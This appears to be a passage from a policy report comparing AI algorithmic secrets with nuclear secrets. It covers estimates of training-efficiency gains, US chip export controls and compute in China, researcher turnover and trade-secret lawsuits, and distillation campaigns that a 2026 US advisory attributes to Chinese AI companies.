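Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, later put the gain at about sixfold a year. A single test cannot track progress for long, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, using this formula:

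score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests. Once models from different years are on one scale, researchers can compare how much compute it took to reach the same capability.

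Matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $11 million in two years if training efficiency improves threefold a year, and less than $3 million if it improves sixfold a year.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it for the experiments that lead to new insights.

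Kaplan's disclosure covers only most of that year's Claude models. Anthropic could have used more than 10²⁶ operations for its strongest models, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. According to backslashN, the total includes post-training, so Anthropic did not get under the threshold by leaving out the later stages of training.

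### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which stages of training researchers count. Estimates based on how well models predict text mostly capture pretraining and can miss large gains from post-training. Kaplan illustrated this with pretraining loss, a measure of a model's errors in predicting text. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 had the lower loss but scored 137, while o3, which had gone through much more reinforcement learning, scored 149.

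Including post-training can raise the estimate a great deal. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a trend to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and estimates an efficiency gain of 16 to 60 times a year. This rate measures how quickly followers can match what a leader has already done, and part of it may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is therefore a poor guide to how quickly leaders discover new methods.

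Patel and Han (2026) found a much lower figure in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with different combinations of publicly available training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, a little less than a doubling each year.

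These results leave out post-training and anything that companies kept secret. The largest models in the experiment used only 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of the level Kaplan mentioned. Patel and Han think that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from worse text. They also argue that the main benefit of many model improvements was to make very large training runs possible, which a small experiment cannot measure.

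The gains could still have come from insights, despite the finding about data. The RAND definition excludes datasets, such as a filtered collection of web pages, but the method for filtering the pages is an insight. One such method is to train a small program to predict which pages will improve a model. It takes one sentence to explain, even though the resulting dataset may be enormous.

The value of an insight also depends on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. The transformer's advantage over the designs it replaced also grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress, and a stolen insight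 could be worth much more to a rival with a large computing cluster than to one with a few hundred chips.

Progress may also have accelerated in 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of the year than from 2022 through 2025. The models' measured capabilities did not accelerate as much, and researchers disagree about why.

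Faster progress makes insights more valuable in total but shortens the lead that each one provides. If an insight doubles a company's effective compute, rivals who improve threefold a year would catch up in about seven and a half months. At sixfold a year, they would need less than five months. A bomb design that worked in 1945 would still work today, so a government has reason to guard it indefinitely, while a company may need to keep many of its algorithmic secrets for only a few months. The shorter period makes each secret easier to protect, but a spy who stays inside the company can also pass on later ones.

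## What a recipient needs to use a stolen insight

Using a stolen training method requires a computing cluster. If advanced chips are as hard to get as plutonium, the United States could tolerate losing algorithmic secrets, because controlling the chips would keep rivals from using them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly agree, writing that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. But they add that a thief without those resources could sell the recipe to someone who has them, or use it to fill one gap instead of copying a whole system.

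### What a thief has to add

Chips are the most expensive thing a recipient needs, but it also needs data and people. A large company or a state can get plenty of ordinary text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate that the world's stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the leading models of early 2025 seemed to use about 15 trillion. Other data, such as problems written by paid experts or records of how customers use a product, is harder to replace. A recipient without customers could use a stolen method for filtering web pages but not one for learning from customers' corrections.

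The recipient also needs engineers who can turn the description into working code, choose the settings it leaves out and keep thousands of chips running together for weeks. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which mattered in bomb design too. AI engineers can probably acquire it faster than weapons designers, who had to build and detonate a device to test a design. An AI engineer can try a method on a small model overnight, see from the model's errors whether the method is working, and restart a failed run from a saved copy.

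A stolen insight can also reduce the number of chips the recipient needs. A thief who learned the Chinchilla rule early, for instance, could have skipped the hundreds of training runs used to find it. A stolen bomb design, by contrast, supplied none of the plutonium needed to build the bomb.

### Chips compared with fissile material

Nobody sells weapons-grade plutonium on the open market, but Nvidia sells AI chips to thousands of customers. The US government permits some sales to China. Since January 15, 2026, it has reviewed applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, case by case rather than presuming denial, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what goes to US customers. Few chips seem to have arrived this way. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang,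 Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November.

A company can also rent chips over the internet without ever possessing them, which is impossible with plutonium. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. It put servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. As Grunewald explains, US rules generally allowed this as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

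Smuggling is a third route. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute China had. Customs records offer some support. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such gaps are imperfect evidence because many servers contain no restricted chips, and countries differ in whether they record where goods were made or where they were shipped from. Nanos, Patel and Sherman nevertheless consider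 the smuggling undeniable in *No Red Flags* (2026), and say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

Accounting for chips is much less exact than accounting for fissile material. A nuclear plant inspector would treat a few missing kilograms of plutonium as an emergency. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

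Chips are also reusable. A cluster that has finished training one model can train another or serve customers, whereas the plutonium in a bomb is gone once the bomb explodes. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that chips have stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years. A smuggler can therefore apply several stolen insights in turn on the same chips. But chips become outdated in a way that plutonium does not, so a country that loses its supply of new chips falls further behind every year.

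The most important difference may be that AI training has no fixed minimum number of chips. A state with half the plutonium it needs cannot build a bomb, but a developer with half the chips it needs can train for twice as long or settle for a somewhat weaker model. Suppose that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum. A cluster of 100,000 could then complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. A cluster of 10,000 would need nearly ten months for the same run, and a cluster of 1,000 would need almost eight years, by which time the model would be worthless. There is therefore a practical minimum cluster size, but it depends on how long the developer can wait and how efficient its methods are, and a stolen insight can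 lower it by making those methods more efficient.

### How much compute China has

The comparison with fissile material works best for making advanced chips. China has spent heavily on its own chip industry but still produces far less than it wants. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate of 1% to 2% of all US production. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

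China has much more AI compute than it produces domestically. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can access about an eighth of the world total, including chips it rents abroad. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese AI companies to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. It estimated that about 24% of their compute came from foreign data centers and 22% from smuggled chips, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*.

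If that estimate is about right, a little over 2% of China's compute could complete the 10²⁶-operation run in a month. In practice, many companies share the chips, customers use a large part of them, and smuggled servers may be in clusters too small for a big run. China's shortage therefore probably does more to limit how many experiments its developers can run and how many users they can serve than to prevent any single training run. A Chinese developer with a stolen training method already has chips to try it on, whereas a Soviet physicist with a stolen bomb design in 1945 had no plutonium.

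The US government has recently made those chips harder to get. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company operates elsewhere (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips that someone else owned. A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this gap by preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

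The new rule requires a license for chips that will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to Chinese companies, wherever the data center is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists several other changes:

- Exporters need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.
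- Data centers that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.
- The rule removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. The removed parts include an export control on model weights.

The controls still have gaps. Chinese companies may build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. The threshold for "significant" compute corresponds to about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed above, that many chips could perform about 10²⁴ operations in 39 days, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ run. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer will be able to do three times as much with the same chips next year. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to hold back the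 same capability, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little in decades.

Even so, the controls seem to be hurting Chinese developers. Z.ai was struggling to finish a model it had planned to release in November, 정 reports. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to foreign compute. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said at the end of November that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Tao (2026) in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*.

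How far China falls behind in compute will depend on enforcement. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the research firm Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese companies can use, including rented chips. It expects the American advantage to peak at seven times in 2027 if President Trump lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers. Strict enforcement, together with an end to H200 licenses, would double the gap from six to twelve times in 2027. By 2030 the gap could be anywhere from three to seventeen times, depending largely on how many chips China makes itself.

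### How far insights can replace chips

A rival with one tenth of the leader's chips needs methods ten times as efficient to match the leader's effective compute. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year and the compute gap is R, the rival needs this many years' worth of insights:

years = ln R / ln g

A tenfold gap equals about 2.1 years of progress at threefold a year (ln 10 / ln 3), or about 1.3 years at sixfold a year (ln 10 / ln 6). The other gaps in the table come from Rhodium Group's scenarios.

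| Leader's advantage in compute | Years of insights at threefold progress | Years of insights at sixfold progress |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 7 times | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 12 times | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 17 times | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Rhodium Group thinks strict enforcement could double the gap in computing power from six to twelve times. That would add the equivalent of only about seven and a half months of insights if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, and less than five months if it grows sixfold. A leak that doubled the efficiency of Chinese training would cancel the effect. Export controls and secrecy therefore depend on each other, and the United States would gain much less from tighter chip controls if its companies kept losing their methods.

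The formula overstates how much theft helps in a race, because the leader uses the same insights. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would still have only a tenth of its effective compute after stealing everything the leader knows. Suppose the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year and its efficiency threefold, the older rates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. The rival would be about 15 months behind if its methods were a year out of date, and about 10 months behind if it stole the missing year of insights, so the theft would save it roughly five months.

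Five months may not be enough to overtake the leader. But the leader's advantage does not prevent a rival from building a model with a particular dangerous capability, just as the much larger American arsenal did not make the first Soviet bombs harmless. *GATE* (2025), a paper on modeling the economic effects of AI automation, notes that better algorithms may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than they make new ones possible. If so, stolen insights would do more to help followers reproduce what the leader has done than to help them pass it.

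### Gains that appear only at scale

The calculation also assumes that an insight improves a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this is often false. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as how it tracks word order or how training adjusts its numbers, and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

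The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that models combining the changes would be 21.7 times as efficient, but they were only 7.9 times as efficient. A thief may gain less than expected from a stolen trick if something in its own recipe already does a similar job.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to compare transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. When the researchers extended these trends to the larger training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes improve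 efficiency more in larger runs. The researchers estimate that all the innovations together improved efficiency less than a hundredfold at small scale.

Applying these results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, while frontier models can have a trillion. Both of the big changes are also public, so a spy in 2026 would be after other insights, which may depend on scale more or less than those two did.

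If current secrets do behave this way, a rival like China would lose only a modest share of their benefit by having less compute. Davidson's hypothetical technique improves efficiency fourfold in a large run and 10% in one 100,000 times smaller. If the gain shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold reduction in scale, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would still improve its efficiency about 3.1-fold. Developers with very small clusters would lose the most.

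### Rediscovery and the case of DeepSeek

A rival can also wait and find the insight for itself. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many math and coding tests.

OpenAI had kept the training recipe secret and hidden the model's full reasoning from users. But it had announced that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and that its results improved with more of this training and more time to think. So competitors knew that the approach worked and roughly where to look, as Soviet engineers did after reading the Smyth Report. According to DeepSeek's account of R1, its method was fairly simple. DeepSeek gave a model problems whose answers a program could check and rewarded correct solutions, and the model learned to write out longer and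 better reasoning. DeepSeek then published the method and the weights, which ended the remaining secrecy.

It is unclear how much of this was independent work. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training on the outputs of another model, in this case OpenAI's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that R1 and DeepSeek's earlier V3 model competed with leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the compute and budget. They attribute this at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models.

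DeepSeek also had far more hardware than the well-known $5.6 million figure suggests. That was its reported compute spending for V3's final training run, and it left out earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. So the episode shows that a company with far fewer chips than OpenAI could catch up quickly, but it doesn't show that a company with almost none could.

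The reasoning insight set OpenAI apart for four months after the company released a product. The full advantage lasted longer, because OpenAI must have had the method working before the September release. A thief would have gained the most during that earlier period, when rivals did not know what to look for. Developers still use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, but the method stopped giving OpenAI an advantage once DeepSeek reproduced it. An insight that leaves no visible trace in a product could remain an advantage for much longer, since nobody outside would know there was anything to rediscover.

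Soon after R1's release, Caputo argued that the shift toward reasoning would undermine policies that treat large pretraining runs as the bottleneck. He cited reports that companies were getting disappointing results from more pretraining. Pretraining has since sped up again, and chips are still valuable for every stage of development. But his broader warning was sound, because a chip control designed around one way of making models can become less effective when developers find another.

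### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that do research could make stolen insights easier to use. If AI agents can turn a short description into working code and test the settings it leaves out, the recipient would need fewer experienced engineers and less detail about the method. Agents could also try many ideas at once, so rivals might rediscover an insight sooner, which would shorten the time it gives its owner an advantage.

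But agents and the experiments they design both run on chips. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could run only about a tenth as many copies of the same agent, and the leader may keep its best models for its own researchers. Using agents for research would then reduce the need for tacit knowledge but increase the need for compute, making chips more like fissile material than they are today. This is mostly inference from how the systems work, and it is hard to say which effect will be larger.

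Secrets could remain just as valuable even if they became obsolete sooner. Rhodium Group says that full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible but may be close. Anthropic and others argue that the United States has limited time to use its compute lead before that happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, by contrast, treats self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. If the first developer to achieve it gains a decisive lead, an insight that saves a rival three months could matter enormously. If the effects are gradual, the same insight is worth roughly the money and time it saves.

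### Which recipients gain most

A stolen insight is most useful to a rival that has enough chips to use it at a scale where it makes a difference, engineers who can work out the missing details, and future models to apply it to. Large Chinese developers meet these conditions even under export controls. A competing American company would too, though its gain would be more a commercial loss for the victim than a national security problem.

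Small states and groups gain the least. A group with 100 H100s could perform about 10²³ operations in a month, a thousandth of the 10²⁶ run. Closing that gap would take more than six years' worth of insights if efficiency tripled each year, or almost four if it grew sixfold, and many of those insights might barely work on such a small cluster. The group would be in much the same position as Libya was with the bomb documents it got from Khan's network, and it might do best to sell a stolen pretraining method.

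Cheap methods for improving a finished model are an exception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out fine-tuning (a little extra training for a particular purpose), prompting techniques, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through tasks in steps. A small team can apply these to a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer has already paid for the expensive initial training. The researchers warn that such methods could let small teams or even individuals amplify a public model's abilities, and that some insights might eventually help people without expertise develop dangerous capabilities. Limiting the supply of chips would do little to prevent the use of these methods.

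## How insights leave with people and products

An insight can reach a rival without theft. Researchers change employers, give talks and publish papers, and outsiders can learn something about a model's training from its behavior. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people move between AI companies all the time, "bringing secrets with them". He suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because a person can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two.

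### How often researchers change employers

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, compared employee retention at the leading AI companies in its 2025 report on tech talent. About 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI.

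How exposed a secret is depends on how many people know it, and companies do not publish that number. The transformer paper had eight authors, which gives some idea of how many people may be involved in a discovery, but more people are needed to use one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that training insights often require broad access within research teams, and that the risk of a leak generally rises with the number of employees and contractors who work with an insight. Young companies may place few limits on what their employees can access. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer in 2025, it described him as one of about 20 initial engineers, with access to components across its entire technology, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*.

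Suppose that employees leave at a steady rate and independently of one another. If a share r of them stays for two years, and N people know a method, the chance that at least one of them leaves within six months is:

1 − r^(N/4)

The exponent is N/4 because six months is a quarter of two years. The table uses SignalFire's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI.

| People who know the method | Chance that one leaves, if 80% stay two years | Chance that one leaves, if 67% stay two years |
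|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 15% | 26% |
| 10 | 43% | 63% |
| 50 | 94% | 99% |

Many people who leave do not join a rival. If one in five does, the chance that a group of 50 loses someone to a rival within six months is the one shown in the row for 10 people. Someone who does join a rival may still keep the secret. The retention figures also cover all employees, not just the researchers who know the best methods, whom companies try hardest to keep and rivals try hardest to hire.

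Meta's recruiting in the summer of 2025 showed how hard AI companies will try to hire their rivals' staff. In June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new "superintelligence" group. An internal memo by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, listed 11 recruits to the group, including seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

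That is the same sum Amodei named for a few lines of code, but an employer making such an offer is mostly paying for the researcher's future work rather than for a secret. In his memo, Zuckerberg credited one recruit with pioneering reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning, which had been OpenAI's great secret of 2024. By the time the recruit moved, DeepSeek had published a working version of the method, so Meta could have had the basic idea for free. The recruit's experience of what had failed along the way was probably worth more than the idea itself.

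Other researchers leave to start competitors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, though one returned in 2024. Some founders took their experience to allied countries. Aidan Gomez, one of the eight, co-founded Cohere in Canada, and former researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in France.

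When a researcher takes an insight from one American company to another, a foreign rival gains nothing directly, but its spies can then target whichever company has weaker security. Chinese companies can also legally recruit researchers themselves. In 2025 ByteDance hired a longtime Google researcher to lead its basic AI research, and Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher its chief AI scientist.

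### Conversations, papers and product behavior

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an insight can leak, many of which do not involve hacking. Their experts rated approaching people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including the least capable. The researchers consider employees who accidentally reveal something in casual conversation, at a social event or in a conference talk a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address. These ratings are the judgments of 20 people rather than counts of actual leaks, which would be very hard to collect because neither person in a conversation may realize that a secret was revealed.

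Companies have more control over what they publish. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, architecture or training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Such a delay makes sense if an insight loses much of its value within a year. It also lets researchers eventually get public credit, which helps a company keep them.

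A product on sale can also reveal part of the method behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that outsiders may be able to infer some of a model's architecture from its test results, outputs and response times. For example, if a very capable model answers unusually quickly and cheaply, competitors might guess that it uses only part of its network for each word, though they would still have to work out how to train such a network. Companies sometimes reveal a technique in their own marketing, because customers want to know why the new model is better.

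### What the law can stop

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, which has voided most non-compete agreements since 1872. Employers there generally cannot stop a researcher from resigning and immediately joining a competitor.

The remaining protection is trade-secret law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue anyone who acquires, discloses or uses its secrets by improper means, if it took reasonable steps to protect them. Copying source code before leaving is the clearest kind of violation. In principle the law also covers memorized secrets, but not general skill, and the two are hard to separate in a researcher's head. A federal court can restrict someone's new job only on evidence of a threatened violation, "not merely on the information the person knows".

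California courts reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which courts in some other states accept. Under this doctrine, a former employee in a sufficiently similar job will end up using the old employer's secrets, even if no one intends it. As the law firm Beck Reed Riden explains in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a California appeals court reasoned in 2002 that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete agreement. Another ruled in 2010 that possessing a secret without using it is not misappropriation.

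### The xAI lawsuits

xAI tested these rules in two lawsuits. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, the early engineer, alleging that he had uploaded confidential material to personal storage three days before resigning to join OpenAI. Li denies wrongdoing. A judge temporarily barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of any confidential material he had, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

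In September xAI sued OpenAI itself. It pointed out that eight employees had left for OpenAI around the same time and alleged that two of them, including Li, had taken source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. She wrote that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", according to MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026). Beck Reed Riden notes that xAI's early success against Li had weakened this second case. Because Li never started at OpenAI, xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used anything he knew.

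The revised complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training techniques that Li understood, and that it wanted to learn about them. Lin dismissed the case for good on June 15. She found that employers routinely ask candidates about past work and that such questions do not imply an attempt to get secrets, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. xAI appealed in July. OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. The separate suit against Li was continuing when Lin ruled.

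Lin's reasoning is sensible as employment law, since a company could hardly hire anyone without asking about their past work. But a candidate can explain a one-page idea in a few minutes of an interview, and only the candidate decides how much to reveal. Interviewers also learn something from hearing which problems the candidate thought were worth solving.

A company would struggle to prove that its secret had reached a competitor. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused a former chief executive of taking its code to a new firm. The new firm demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another former employee had left WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The new firm had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. The court ruled that this evidence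 was enough for a preliminary injunction.

AI companies rarely leave such clear signs. They release more capable models every few months, and outsiders can't directly observe how those models were trained. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's reasoning models within about four months of their release, largely with a method it could plausibly have developed itself. If an honest competitor could make the same improvement in four months, a court would not find that pace suspicious, even if the company in question had heard the idea in an interview.

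A suit that Apple filed against OpenAI in July 2026 shows what stronger evidence might look like. Apple alleges that a senior OpenAI executive told Apple employees interviewing there to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' secrets. Apple can investigate who had a prototype and when, but a company can't do the same for a sentence that an employee remembers.

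### Paid leave and lifelong secrecy

Some employers outside California pay departing staff to wait before joining a rival. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had non-compete agreements with some employees in Britain that lasted six months to a year, with full pay.

Rivals can often catch up on an algorithmic secret within months, so in many cases what a researcher knows would be out of date after a year away. Paying someone to wait is also cheap by the industry's standards, since six months' pay for a researcher who earns $1 million a year is $500,000. The researcher loses more by falling behind in a fast-moving field, which may make talented people reluctant to sign. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in 1999 that Silicon Valley outgrew Boston's technology industry partly because California let employees take what they knew to new firms. A country that stopped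 such moves might protect its secrets better but make fewer valuable discoveries.

People who work on nuclear weapons accept much stricter terms than people who work at AI companies. Their duty to protect Restricted Data comes from federal law rather than a contract with one employer. It lasts for life and covers what they remember as well as what they could copy. Someone who passes on such data with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. A retired designer needs official review before publishing anything on the subject.

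Lifelong secrecy duties are easier to enforce on nuclear weapons designers because they have few places to work. A designer who leaves Los Alamos can lawfully do the same work at Livermore, which belongs to the same government, but not at a startup. AI researchers have many possible employers, and what they know is useful to all of them. Brundage doubts that AI companies could require security clearances for everyone, because many of the people they depend on are not US citizens. A US-led AGI project that imposed lifelong duties would have to decide which parts of an ordinary AI researcher's knowledge were secret, and some recruits would have learned those parts before they joined.

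### Distillation

Distillation needs no insider at all. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and collects the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to make each successive word of those answers more probable:

loss = −Σ log P(next word of the teacher's answer)

P is the probability the student assigns to the right word, given the question and the answer so far. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, and the student's answers gradually become like the teacher's.

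At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a good model in 2025, ten billion tokens of answers cost only $150,000. But ten billion tokens is less than 0.1% of the text that a leading model of early 2025 seems to have trained on, so the developer of the student model still has to do its own pretraining.

In its paper on R1, DeepSeek tested how much a smaller model could learn from R1's answers alone. It trained a publicly available model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had written, and the model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult high school math competition. The same model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it directly. Copying a strong model worked better than repeating that model's own training method on a small one. But someone first had to create the strong model, and DeepSeek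 concluded that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Distillation transfers behavior, such as how to solve a kind of problem or write a legal memo, but not most of the training method, including the architecture, the data filtering and the settings that kept a long run stable. A company that relies on distillation therefore has to collect more data whenever the teacher model improves. Competitors can learn some of the method when the teacher's reasoning is visible, because the written steps show what their own training should aim for. This was presumably one reason OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1.

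### The September 2026 advisory

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They accept that distillation is generally legitimate, but object that these companies broke the American developers' terms of use and hid their identities, often by using a gray market of intermediaries.

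Some of the campaigns were apparently very quick. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released for general use only in June, three months before the advisory. MiniMax allegedly also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. This benefit differs from distillation because the American model does some of the engineering.

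The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it, but the dates in at least one part of the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the original V3 and R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but distilling those two models cannot explain how DeepSeek caught up in January 2025.

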